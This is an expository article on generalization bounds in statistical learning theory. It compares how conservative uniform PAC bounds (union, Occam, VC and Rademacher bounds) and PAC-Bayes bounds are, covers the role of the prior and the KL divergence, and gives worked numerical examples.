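# Uniform PAC bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds: how conservative each is, how the prior matters, and when the uniform bound is preferable

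## What a generalization bound promises

A generalization bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a learned predictor can do on new data than it did on its training data. Uniform PAC ("probably approximately correct") bounds, the oldest kind, give the same limit to every candidate predictor. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to a predictor that chooses among the candidates at random, and the limit depends on how far its probabilities are from a prior, which is a distribution fixed before anyone saw the data. Both kinds are often conservative, meaning that the limit is valid but larger than the actual gap between the predictor's performance on training data and on new data.

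### The setting

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning*, introduces the subject with the example of a university that wants to predict from homework grades whether a student will pass the final exam. The data are n students from last year, each with a grade average and a result. A hypothesis h is a candidate rule, such as "everyone above 60 passes". The class H is the set of all rules under consideration, here one for each possible threshold. A loss function assigns each prediction a number from 0 to 1. The zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

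The risk L(h) is the expected loss of h on a new student. The training error L̂(h) is its average loss on the n students in the data, and the generalization gap is L(h) − L̂(h). The university can compute the training error but not the risk, because the risk depends on an unknown probability distribution.

The theory assumes very little about that distribution, but it does assume that the n examples are independent draws from it and that new examples also come from it. Seldin gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Both are in English, but the accuracy may change dramatically and the bounds no longer apply. In the exam example, a new examiner with different habits could have the same effect.

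A sample can be misleading even when the assumptions hold. A fair coin can come up heads a thousand times in a row, and an analyst who sees only those flips will wrongly conclude that the coin is biased. A bound therefore holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, where δ is the failure probability. Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata (2018), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, describe δ as the probability of being misled by the training set. In "probably approximately correct" (PAC), "probably" refers to the 1 − δ, and "approximately" refers to the error that remains even when the sample is representative.

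The idea behind the name PAC comes from Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). Valiant called a class of programs learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a close approximation to any program in the class, whatever the distribution of the examples. He used one adjustable parameter to control both the chance of failure and the size of the error, but noted that two separate parameters would be more precise. Later work generally uses two.

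### One hypothesis, fixed in advance

Suppose the university borrows its rule from another university and commits to it before looking at its own data. The losses of h on the n students are then independent draws with mean L(h), and estimating the risk is like estimating the bias of a coin from n flips. Hoeffding's inequality covers this case:

P( L(h) − L̂(h) ≥ ε ) ≤ exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the form that most of the literature uses. With probability at least 1 − δ,

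L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

For n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the width is about 0.012. With only 100 examples it is ten times larger, about 0.12, because it shrinks with the square root of n. The width is much less sensitive to δ. Cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0001 at n = 10,000 raises the width only to about 0.021.

The proof is short, and PAC-Bayes proofs reuse most of it. Alquier (2024), in *User-friendly Introduction to PAC-Bayes Bounds*, starts by multiplying the gap by tn, for some positive number t, and taking the exponential. Markov's inequality limits how often a non-negative quantity can be many times larger than its mean, so it is enough to bound the mean of that exponential. Because the examples are independent, this mean splits into a product of n factors. Hoeffding's lemma shows that each factor is at most exp(t²/8). The probability of a gap of at least ε is therefore at most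 exp(nt²/8 − ntε), which is smallest at t = 4ε, where it equals exp(−2nε²). Without independence, the product step fails and the conclusion can fail too, because, as Seldin points out, the average of dependent draws need not approach its expectation.

The risk of h is fixed but unknown, while its training error varies with the sample. The 0.05 means that in at least 95% of samples, the training error of h does not understate its risk by more than 0.012. Concluding from the observed training error that the risk is low with 95% probability would require further assumptions about which risks were likely before seeing the sample.

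The same formula is also the simplest test-set bound. A hypothesis from any training procedure counts as fixed with respect to examples that played no part in choosing it. If it makes errors on 3% of 10,000 such examples, then with 95% confidence its risk is at most about 4.2%. (Sharper formulas exist for small error rates.) Calling the examples a test set is not enough if people also use them to choose the hypothesis. Seldin describes someone who tunes a nearest-neighbour classifier, dislikes its test error, tries a neural network on the same test set and adopts the network because it did better. The network's test error is then no longer an unbiased estimate of its risk, because the test set was used to choose the network.

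A small gap also does not guarantee a good predictor. A rule with a training error of 0.48 and a gap of at most 0.012 generalizes almost perfectly, but its risk is only guaranteed to be at most 0.492, which is barely better than tossing a coin. Valiant's definition guarantees low error only because it assumes that the program to be learned belongs to the class. Generalization bounds do not make that assumption, so the designer of H has to include a hypothesis with low risk. A richer class is more likely to contain one, but it also gives more room for misleading results, which makes it harder to keep the gap small.

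### What changes when the data choose the hypothesis

Learning procedures compare many hypotheses on the sample and keep one that did well. Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the hypothesis they keep, because it requires a hypothesis fixed before the sample is seen.

A bound that holds for one fixed rule can fail for a rule selected using the data. Suppose the labels are fair coin flips, so that every rule has a risk of exactly 0.5, and an analyst writes down 1,000 random rules before drawing 100 examples. For any one rule, Hoeffding's inequality at δ = 0.05 guarantees that the training error falls more than 0.122 below the risk, which here means 37 errors or fewer, in at most 5% of samples. The exact figure is about 0.6%, so the inequality is already conservative for a single rule. But the best of the 1,000 rules makes 37 errors or fewer in more than 99% of samples, and typically makes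 about 34. If the analyst selects that rule and applies the single-rule formula, the reported upper bound on the risk will typically be about 0.46, although the true risk is 0.5.

With a rich enough class, the failure is total. Seldin imagines predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even or an odd day. The sample is n random students out of 2n, and the class contains every possible assignment of "even" and "odd" to ID numbers. Some hypothesis in the class therefore has zero training error. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and on them the chosen hypothesis can do no better than guess, so its expected risk is at least 1/4. With n = 10,000, the expected gap between risk and training error is at least 0.25, while the Hoeffding width is 0.012. A larger n does not help if the number of students grows with it.

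The inequality fails because the sample has influenced h. When h is fixed, swapping one training example for a fresh one doesn't change h, so the training examples are typical of future ones. But a procedure that picks h for its low training error might have picked a different h after the same swap. The chosen h's losses on the sample are therefore no longer independent draws with mean L(h), and their average tends to be below L(h).

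Both families of bounds correct for this by adding to the width, but they measure the amount of selection differently. A uniform bound limits the gap for every hypothesis in H, so it also limits the gap for the selected one, however the procedure chose it. For a finite class, the proof adds up the failure probabilities of all the hypotheses, a step known as the union bound.

A PAC-Bayes bound replaces the single selected hypothesis with a probability distribution Q over H, called the posterior, and limits the average gap under Q. To make a prediction, the learner draws a hypothesis from Q and applies it. The correction depends on the distance between Q and a prior P, a distribution over H that the analyst fixed without using the sample. If Q equals P, the learner has not used the data to select among hypotheses. As Q concentrates on the hypotheses that happened to fit the sample, the correction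 grows. Seldin notes as an advantage that when two hypotheses have similar training errors, the learner can split the probability between them and avoid an unnecessary selection.

### Measuring the distance between Q and P

PAC-Bayes bounds usually measure that distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a finite or countable class,

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(h) ln( Q(h) / P(h) )

where the sum runs over the hypotheses in H. It is the average, under Q, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. For continuous classes an integral over densities takes the place of the sum. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

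Suppose a class has two hypotheses and the prior P gives each probability 1/2. If the data lead the learner to put 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other, the divergence is 0.9 ln(1.8) + 0.1 ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. If the learner puts all the probability on one hypothesis, the divergence is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. If the learner leaves both at 1/2, the divergence is zero, its minimum. The divergence also depends on the prior. If P had given one hypothesis a probability of only 0.01, putting all the probability on that hypothesis would give a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. If P had given it zero, the divergence would be infinite.

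The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. Swapping them in the 0.9 and 0.1 example gives about 0.51 instead of 0.37.

When Q puts all its probability on a single hypothesis h, KL(Q‖P) reduces to ln(1/P(h)). With M hypotheses of equal prior weight, this is ln M, the term that the union bound contributes to a uniform bound for a finite class. Alquier explains that PAC-Bayes bounds can handle infinite classes because they replace that logarithm with KL(Q‖P).

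The same formula can also compare two error rates. It is then usually written in lower case, as kl(p̂‖p), where p̂ is an observed rate and p a true one. Seldin shows that the probability of observing exactly the rate p̂ in n independent trials is at most exp(−n kl(p̂‖p)). For 90 heads in 100 flips of a fair coin, this gives exp(−36.8). Hoeffding's inequality gives exp(−32), which is more than a hundred times larger. For this reason, many PAC-Bayes bounds have a divergence between error rates on the left and a divergence between distributions over hypotheses on the right.

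### Three meanings of "uniform"

The word "uniform" turns up in three places in this literature, and it is easy to confuse them.

A uniform bound has the same width for every hypothesis in H, from the simplest to the most complex.

A uniform prior gives equal weight to each hypothesis in a finite class. Choosing it as P does not turn a PAC-Bayes bound into a uniform bound. With M hypotheses, the divergence still ranges from zero, when Q equals P, to ln M, when Q puts all its weight on a single hypothesis.

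Once the prior P is fixed, a PAC-Bayes bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every posterior Q simultaneously. McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, describes the theorem as "a uniform statement over distributions". A learner can therefore look at the data before choosing Q, and can even search for the Q with the best bound. The width of the bound still varies with Q.

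Shawe-Taylor and Rivasplata use "uniform" in another sense, calling a bound uniform over data distributions when it holds whatever distribution produced the examples. Uniform PAC bounds and PAC-Bayes bounds both have this property in their standard forms, and "distribution-free" is a less confusing name for it.

### Where the two families came from

Uniform bounds came first. Alquier credits Vapnik and Chervonenkis, in work published in 1968, with the tools for analysing the hypothesis with the lowest training error when the class is infinite. Valiant, working in computer science, asked which classes of logical formulas a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps, whatever the distribution of examples. He cited evidence from cryptography that some easily computed functions are not learnable in this sense. The bounds considered here also hold for any distribution, but they mostly leave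 out running time.

The PAC-Bayes line began with *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997). *Data Dependent Priors in PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Shawe-Taylor, 2010) describes that paper's bound as based on the volume of a sphere that fits inside the version space (the set of hypotheses that agree with all the training data) and also dependent on the dimension of the space.

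A year later, *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (McAllester, 1998) presented the first theorems to carry the name. One of them covered a learner that picks a subset of the class and then draws a hypothesis from it in proportion to the prior. The aim, according to the journal version (McAllester, 1999), was to let an analyst use an informative prior and still have a guarantee for every distribution of independent examples. *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* (McAllester, 1999) then extended the results to arbitrary posteriors, with the KL divergence as the penalty. Robert Schapire later found a more direct proof, which went into the 2003 version.

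As Shawe-Taylor explains, a poor prior may make a PAC-Bayes bound wide, but the bound remains valid. The conclusions of a Bayesian analysis, by contrast, depend on the prior being right. PAC-Bayes theorems also do not require Q to come from Bayes' rule.

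## How a uniform bound is built and why it is conservative

For a finite class, extending Hoeffding's inequality from one hypothesis to all of them at once takes only a few lines.

### The union bound

The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. This fact is the union bound. Call a sample misleading for h if the gap L(h) − L̂(h) is at least ε. By Hoeffding's inequality, a sample is misleading for any given h with probability at most exp(−2nε²). If the class H contains |H| hypotheses, the probability that the sample is misleading for at least one of them is at most |H| exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

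L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

For a class of 2^20 (about a million) hypotheses, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, ln|H| is 13.9 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the width is about 0.029. For a single hypothesis it was 0.012. The bound is only 2.4 times as wide for a million times as many hypotheses, because the width depends on their number only through its logarithm.

The union bound also corrects the earlier example of the best of 1,000 random rules on 100 coin-flip labels, where the single-rule formula gave a false upper limit of 0.46. The union bound has a width of 0.22, which raises the limit to 0.56, and this limit is correct. The width is also fairly tight, since no rule has a gap above 0.19 in 96% of samples.

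Seldin points out that small finite classes arise in practice whenever someone uses a validation set to choose from a short list of trained models. Picking the best of 20 models on 10,000 held-out examples raises the width from 0.012 to 0.017, provided the analyst settles on the 20 models before seeing any of the results. The class of all assignments of "even" and "odd" to 2n student numbers is at the other extreme, with 2^(2n) members and a width of at least 0.83 however large n is. The expected gap in that example was at least 0.25, so the bound is valid but close to useless.

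### Unequal shares of δ

The argument above gives every hypothesis the same share of the failure probability, δ/|H|. Nothing requires the shares to be equal. The analyst can choose weights P(h) that add up to at most 1, and give each h the share δP(h). Adding up the shares again gives at most δ. The result is the Occam bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

L(h) − L̂(h) ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

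With P(h) = 1/|H|, this is the previous bound. With other weights, it still holds for all hypotheses at once, but its width depends on the hypothesis.

Favouring a few hypotheses widens the bound for the others only slightly. Suppose the analyst picks 32 simple rules from the class of 2^20 and divides half of δ equally among them and the other half equally among the rest. The width falls from 0.029 to 0.019 for the 32 rules and rises from 0.0290 to 0.0296 for the others, since halving a weight adds only ln 2 to the numerator.

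The analyst has to choose the weights before seeing the sample. Hoeffding's inequality holds for a failure probability set in advance, so shifting weight to the selected rule afterwards would invalidate the proof. A bad choice of weights made in advance only makes the bound wider.

Unequal weights also extend the bound to countably infinite classes. Seldin works this out for binary decision trees of any depth. There are 2^(2^d) trees of depth d, because each of the 2^d leaves can have either label. If a total weight of 1/2^(d+1) is divided equally among the trees of each depth d, the weights sum to 1 over the class. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the width is about 0.024 for a tree of depth 3 and about 0.19 for a tree of depth 10.

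The name comes from Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) connects the bound to this advice through description length. If the analyst fixes a language in which every description marks its own end, then P(h) = 2^(−length of h in bits) is a valid set of weights. Each extra bit adds 0.69 to the numerator. The theorem does not imply that short rules are more likely to be true, and a different language would favour different rules.

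Langford applied the Occam bound to decision trees on public datasets, describing each tree by the sequence of choices the learning algorithm made. The bound was never vacuous, and on some of the smaller datasets it was tighter than a test-set bound computed on a held-out 20% of the examples. The Occam bound is a special case of PAC-Bayes bounds, up to a small logarithmic term.

### Small training errors

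Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest variance that a loss between 0 and 1 can have. For the zero-one loss, this variance occurs at a risk of 1/2. The losses of an accurate rule vary much less, so a bound that accounts for their variance can be tighter.

The simplest case is a hypothesis that makes no training errors. If its risk is above ε, the probability of n correct predictions in a row is at most (1 − ε)^n, which is at most exp(−nε). The union bound then shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h with zero training error satisfies

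L(h) ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n

The formula for this limit has no square root, so halving the limit takes twice as many examples instead of four times as many. For the class of 2^20 hypotheses and 10,000 examples, the limit is about 0.0017, seventeen times smaller than 0.029.

A single formula covers both cases and everything between them. In *Computable Shell Decomposition Bounds*, Langford and McAllester (2004) apply the union bound to the divergence between error rates, kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)). In its one-sided form, their theorem limits this divergence to (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/n for every h whose risk exceeds its training error. The bound on the risk is the largest value that satisfies this inequality, which a computer can find numerically. With the same class and sample, the gap between risk and training error is at most 0.011 when the training error is 3%, whereas the Hoeffding version gives 0.029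 for any training error.

### Infinite classes

If the university can place its pass mark anywhere on a continuous scale, the class of thresholds is infinite and so is ln|H|. But all thresholds between two neighbouring grades label the sample identically, so a threshold can split n students with different grades in only n + 1 ways. The growth function m(n) is the largest number of different labellings that the class can produce on n points, which is n + 1 for thresholds.

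A union bound over labellings of the sample does not work directly, because two thresholds that agree on every student in the sample can still have different risks on account of students outside it. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided this problem by imagining a second sample of the same size n, usually called a ghost sample. Let L̂′(h) be the error of h on the ghost sample.

Suppose the real sample is misleading for some h, meaning that L(h) − L̂(h) is at least ε. The ghost sample was not used to choose this h, so for large enough n, L̂′(h) is at least L(h) − ε/2 with probability at least 1/2. In that case, L̂′(h) exceeds L̂(h) by at least ε/2. The probability that the real sample is misleading for some hypothesis is therefore at most twice the probability that L̂′ exceeds L̂ by at least ε/2 on some hypothesis.

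The second event involves only 2n examples, on which the class produces at most m(2n) labellings. We can treat these examples as drawn together and then split at random into two halves. For any one labelling, the error rates on the two halves differ by ε/2 or more with probability at most exp(−nε²/8). Summing over the labellings and doubling gives a bound of 2m(2n) exp(−nε²/8).

This is useful only if m(2n) grows more slowly than an exponential in n, and the VC dimension determines whether it does. The VC dimension d is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold passes the weaker of two students and fails the stronger. Lines through the origin of a plane can label two points in all four ways but three points in at most six of the eight, so their VC dimension is 2. Linear separators in k dimensions that need not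 pass through the origin have VC dimension k + 1.

A result known as Sauer's lemma shows that m(n) is at most (en/d)^d once n is at least d. The number of labellings doubles with each new point at first, and then grows only polynomially. Putting this into the ghost-sample argument, and doubling the failure probability once more to cover gaps in both directions, gives a standard form of the VC bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

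|L(h) − L̂(h)| ≤ √( (8d/n) ln(2en/d) + (8/n) ln(4/δ) )

The growth function is a maximum over all possible sets of points. Rademacher complexity measures the richness of the class on the points that actually occurred. Give each example a random sign σᵢ, +1 or −1, by flipping a fair coin, and find the hypothesis whose losses ℓᵢ(h) line up best with the signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average of that best score over all the coin flips:

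R̂(H) = E_σ [ max over h of (1/n) Σ σᵢ ℓᵢ(h) ]

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between true and training error is at most 2R̂(H) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) for every hypothesis, where R̂(H) is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the class. If the class can label the sample in every way, R̂(H) is 1/2, so the bound exceeds 1 and is vacuous. If the class produces few labellings of the sample, R̂(H) is small even when the VC dimension is large. Computing R̂(H) exactly requires finding the best fit to random labels, which can be as hard as training.

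Using the data does not always make the bound tighter. For the 1,000 random rules and 100 examples, R̂(H) is about 0.16 and the Rademacher bound is 0.73, more than three times the union bound.

### How much the constants matter

Computers store parameters with finite precision, so a class with ten parameters is finite in practice. With 32 bits per parameter, it has 2^320 members, and the union bound applies. The table compares the two approaches for a class with ten parameters and VC dimension 10, at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

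| Bound | Width |
|---|---|
| VC bound, standard form above | 0.27 |
| VC formula used by Langford and McAllester, without the factor 8 | 0.09 |
| Union bound, 32 bits per parameter | 0.11 |
| Union bound, 16 bits per parameter | 0.08 |
| Union bound, 8 bits per parameter | 0.05 |

The crude union bound over 2^320 hypotheses is tighter than the standard VC bound by a factor of 2.5, even though the VC argument is far more sophisticated, because the ghost-sample steps in that argument introduce a factor of 8. Langford and McAllester made a similar comparison with 1,000 examples and concluded that a union bound over coarsely rounded parameters can be tighter than a VC bound. The ranking depends on the version of the VC theorem, however. Their VC formula has a smaller constant, and with it the VC bound is tighter than the 32-bit union bound at 10,000 examples.

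The difference is even larger for the exam rule. If the university records grades as whole numbers from 0 to 100, there are 102 distinct thresholds, and the union bound has a width of 0.020, compared with 0.11 for the standard VC bound with d = 1.

No choice of constants makes the uniform bound useful for a large neural network. For a network with a million 32-bit weights trained on 60,000 examples, ln|H| is about 22 million and the width is 13.6, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1. The version for zero training error gives an upper limit of 370 on the error rate. A width of 0.1 would require more than a billion examples. With only 60,000, the network could have at most 53 such weights for the same width. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, warns that uniform bounds may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly. Ebtekar, Hutter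 and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider it still unclear whether uniform convergence explains why practical networks avoid overfitting.

### Where the extra width comes from

Some of the width comes from the inequality for a single hypothesis, but this waste is small and easy to avoid. In the example of the 1,000 random rules, replacing Hoeffding's inequality with exact binomial probabilities lowers the union bound from 0.22 to 0.19, which removes practically all of the slack. In an example from Langford, a rule with a weight of 0.1 makes 38 errors on 100 examples. At δ = 0.1, the upper limit on its risk is 0.54 with the usual approximation and 0.51 with exact probabilities.

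Overlapping failures can loosen the bound more. The union bound adds up failure probabilities as if no sample could mislead two hypotheses at once. In the extreme case, which Langford also considers, all the classifiers are identical. The correct width for 2^20 copies of one rule is 0.012, but the union bound still gives 0.029. In real classes the overlap is partial. Pass marks of 60 and 61 give different results only for the few students who scored between them, so a sample that misleads the university about one will usually mislead it about the other.

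The Occam bound can hardly be tightened if the hypotheses make their errors independently. Langford proves this by constructing a problem in which each classifier uses its own noisy clue about the label, and the clues are independent given the label. The Occam bound with exact binomial probabilities then fails with probability at least δ − δ². For δ = 0.05, this minimum is 0.0475, while the theorem allows a failure probability of at most 0.05. Any general improvement on the Occam bound therefore needs additional information, such as how similar the hypotheses are.

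A uniform bound also has to cover the worst hypotheses in the class, including those the learner would never confuse with a good one. Langford and McAllester describe a class in which one hypothesis has a training error of 0 and all the others have 1/2. Once the sample is large enough to show that the others have risks near 1/2, none of them could plausibly have produced a training error of 0, but they still count toward ln|H|.

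Langford and McAllester propose a remedy called a shell bound, which counts, for each possible value of the risk, only the hypotheses whose training error is near that value. If ln|H| = 1,000, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 in their example, the ordinary union bound limits the risk of the good hypothesis to about 0.095, and the shell bound limits it to about 0.0014. The example is idealised, since in most classes the training errors are spread out. But Langford and McAllester argue that the effect is also strong for large decision trees, because only a tiny fraction of possible trees have an error rate far from 1/2.

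The VC bound is conservative partly because it has to hold for every data distribution, including those whose inputs can be labeled in the most ways. The actual distribution may allow far fewer labelings. For example, linear separators through the origin in ten dimensions have a VC dimension of 10, but if all the inputs lie on one straight line that misses the origin, the separators can label 20,000 of them in only 40,000 ways. With that count, the ghost-sample argument gives a width of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for the VC bound. Rademacher complexity can reflect this difference because it depends on the actual inputs.

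Finally, the width of the uniform bound does not depend on what the learning algorithm does. Seldin compares uniform bounds to an all-you-can-eat buffet, where customers pay the same however little they eat. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) notes that guarantees for a whole class can be too restrictive, because a complex class may still contain hypotheses that generalize well. In the student-number example, an algorithm that ignores the data and always answers "even" has a gap of at most 0.012 with 95% probability at n = 10,000, while the uniform bound for its class is 0.83.

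### What the conservatism buys

Uniform bounds are also easy to use because they don't depend on how the learner chooses a rule. The learner can try several algorithms, stop training early, and replace an odd-looking rule with one picked by hand. The guarantee still holds as long as the final rule belongs to the class, and it applies to that rule itself, so the learner doesn't need to randomize.

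Part of the uniform bound's width is needed to cover the worst data distribution. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (Kontorovich and Pinelis, 2016) gives a lower bound on the expected excess risk, which is the expected difference between the risk of the learned hypothesis and the lowest risk in the class. For any class and any learning algorithm, some distribution makes this difference at least about 0.17√(d/n) when n is much larger than d. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, that is 0.0054.

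The difficult distribution places each example at random on one of ten points that the class can label in every possible way. At each point, one label appears 51.2% of the time and the other 48.8%. The learner sees about 1,000 labels per point and can do no better than choose the majority label. The majority label is the less likely one about 23% of the time, and each such mistake adds 2.4 percentage points to the error rate at that point, so the error rate rises by 0.0054 on average. The bias is set at this size because a larger one would be easier to detect and a smaller one would add less error per mistake.

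This result also limits how narrow a uniform bound can be. If every gap between training error and true error, in either direction, is at most w, then the hypothesis with the lowest training error has an excess risk of at most 2w. This is because its true error can exceed its training error by up to w, and the best hypothesis can have a training error up to w above its true error. No uniform bound that holds for all distributions can therefore shrink faster than √(d/n). The VC bound shrinks at that rate, up to logarithmic and constant factors.

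Most of the looseness comes from the constant. Suppose the labels at the ten points are fair coin flips, and the class consists of all 1,024 ways to label them. In 95% of samples, the largest gap in the class is at most about 0.018. The union bound gives 0.022, which is nearly tight. The standard VC bound gives 0.27, which is fifteen times too wide even though this distribution is close to the worst case.

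No uniform bound can work for classes of infinite VC dimension. Seldin shows this by extending the student-number example to all such classes. For every number of examples n, there is a problem in which the largest gap has an expected value of at least 0.25 and is at least 0.125 with probability at least 1/8.

*An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) describes how close uniform arguments come to the optimal rates. A technique called chaining groups similar hypotheses together, which reduces the double counting of overlapping failures. When even the best hypothesis makes a substantial number of errors, chaining removes the logarithm and gives the optimal rate of √(d/n) for a learner that minimizes training error. When some hypothesis makes no errors, the optimal rate is d/n, and the uniform analysis of the same learner gives a rate that is larger by a factor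 of ln(n/d), or about 7 for d = 10 and n = 10,000.

Mathiasen and colleagues construct a different learner that attains the optimal rate in both situations and everywhere between them, but the leading constant in their theorem is 700 million. With d = 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound is vacuous until the sample contains more than nine billion examples, even if the class includes a perfect hypothesis.

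## How a PAC-Bayes bound is built and what it guarantees

The union bound adds one failure probability per hypothesis, so it needs a countable class. A PAC-Bayes proof bounds a single average over the class, weighted by the prior P, and uses it to derive a bound for every posterior Q. This also works for continuous classes, but the resulting bound applies to an average over hypotheses, weighted by Q.

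Let L(Q) be the average risk under Q and L̂(Q) the average training error under Q. The version that Alquier treats as central, because many other bounds follow from it, goes back to Langford and Seeger. With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior Q satisfies

kl( L̂(Q) ‖ L(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ) ) / n

As before, kl compares two error rates and KL compares two distributions over hypotheses.

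### The proof

The proof starts from the change-of-measure inequality, which involves no sampling at all. For any function f on the class, and any Q and P,

E_Q[ f(h) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[ exp(f(h)) ]

For a countable class, we can derive it by writing the average of exp(f) under P as an average under Q, with each exp(f(h)) multiplied by P(h)/Q(h). The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so ln E_P[exp(f)] is at least the average under Q of f(h) − ln(Q(h)/P(h)), which is E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P).

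Suppose P gives two hypotheses equal weight and f is 0 on one and 3 on the other. Then ln E_P[exp(f)] is 2.36. If Q puts all its weight on the hypothesis with f = 3, the left side is 3 and the right side is 2.36 + 0.69 = 3.05. If Q puts 95.3% of its weight there, both sides equal 2.86. As *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (2011) points out, the inequality becomes an equality when f = ln(Q/P), so this step need not loosen the bound.

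The PAC-Bayes proof applies the inequality to f(h) = n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)), which is large when the sample is misleading for h. It then bounds the average of exp(f(h)) over samples for one fixed h. With the zero-one loss, the number of errors k follows a binomial distribution. Multiplying the probability of k errors by exp(n·kl(k/n‖L(h))) cancels the unknown risk L(h) and leaves the probability that a rule with a risk of exactly k/n makes k errors, which is at most 1. The average is the sum of these probabilities over the n + 1 possible values of k, so it is at most n + 1.

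Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*, lowered this limit to 2√n and extended it to any loss between 0 and 1. For n = 10,000, the logarithm of the limit falls from 9.2 to 5.3. Maurer also proved a lower limit of √n, so little further improvement is possible with this choice of f.

Since the upper bound of 2√n holds for each fixed h, it also holds after averaging over h under P. The proof then switches the order of the averages, taking the one over P first and the one over samples second. This is the only step that needs a prior chosen independently of the data. If P changed with the sample, its weights could not be moved outside the average over samples.

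The bound can fail if the prior is chosen after seeing the data. In the student-number example, suppose the analyst trains on 10,000 students, finds a hypothesis with no training errors, and only then declares a prior with all its weight on that hypothesis. With Q equal to P, the divergence is zero, and the formula would give an upper bound of 0.083% on the risk, even though the expected risk is at least 25%.

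After the exchange, the quantity Z = E_P[exp(f(h))] depends only on the sample, and its mean is at most 2√n. Markov's inequality then implies that Z exceeds 2√n/δ with probability at most δ. Because the proof needs to bound only this one random quantity, it doesn't divide δ among the hypotheses, however many the class contains.

In every other sample, the change-of-measure inequality bounds the average of n·kl(L̂(h)‖L(h)) under Q by KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ). This holds for every Q at once because Z does not depend on Q. Because kl is jointly convex in its two arguments, the divergence between the average error rates is at most the average of the divergences. Dividing by n gives the theorem.

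### Widths and rates

Pinsker's inequality states that kl(p‖q) is at least 2(p − q)². Substituting it gives a weaker bound with an explicit width:

L(Q) − L̂(Q) ≤ √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n) )

This bound has the same form as the union bound, with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln|H| and an additional ln(2√n) term. When Q equals P, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the width is 0.020, compared with 0.012 for Hoeffding's inequality on a single hypothesis, and the difference comes entirely from the ln(2√n) term.

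The kl form is never looser than this relaxation, and it is much tighter at low error rates. The table gives the upper limit on L(Q) for n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05.

| KL(Q‖P) in nats | Square-root form, training error 3% | kl form, training error 3% | kl form, training error 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0% | 3.7% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 4.1% | 0.18% |
| 100 | 10.4% | 6.2% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 25.5% | 17.2% | 9.6% |

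Write B for the right side of the theorem, (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/n. A refined version of Pinsker's inequality shows how the limit depends on the training error:

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + √( 2 L̂(Q) B ) + 2B

If the average training error is zero, the square-root term disappears and the limit is proportional to B. If KL(Q‖P) also stays about the same as n grows, B shrinks like 1/n, up to a logarithmic factor. If the training error stays well above zero, the square-root term dominates and the rate is 1/√n. Seldin notes that the faster rate comes from the kl divergence, not from PAC-Bayes, since an Occam bound built on kl has it too.

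The constants have improved since the first bound for general classes. The width in McAllester's 1999 theorem is √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) + (5/2) ln n + 8)/(2n − 1)]. At n = 10,000 and zero divergence, this is 0.041, twice the width of the square-root form above. At a divergence of 100 nats, the two widths are closer, at 0.082 and 0.074, because the divergence outweighs the other terms.

### Catoni's bound and the Gibbs posterior

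Other choices of f lead to other bounds. If f(h) = λ(L(h) − L̂(h)) for some positive number λ, Hoeffding's lemma limits the average of exp(f) over samples to exp(λ²/(8n)). The remaining steps are the same as before, and the result is a bound that Alquier takes from early work by Catoni. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

L(Q) ≤ L̂(Q) + λ/(8n) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) ) / λ

The ln(2√n) term is gone, but the analyst has to fix λ before seeing the data. The best value is √(8n(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))), which depends on a divergence known only after training. Alquier therefore prepares a list of values in advance and applies a union bound to them. For n = 10,000, there are ten powers of e between 1 and n, so using them as the list adds ln 10 = 2.3 to the numerator instead of the 5.3 from ln(2√n). The best λ may fall between two entries, so the list doesn't always give a tighter bound.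 With a divergence of 100 nats, its width is 0.073, against 0.074 for the square-root form, but with 36 nats it is wider, at 0.051 against 0.047.

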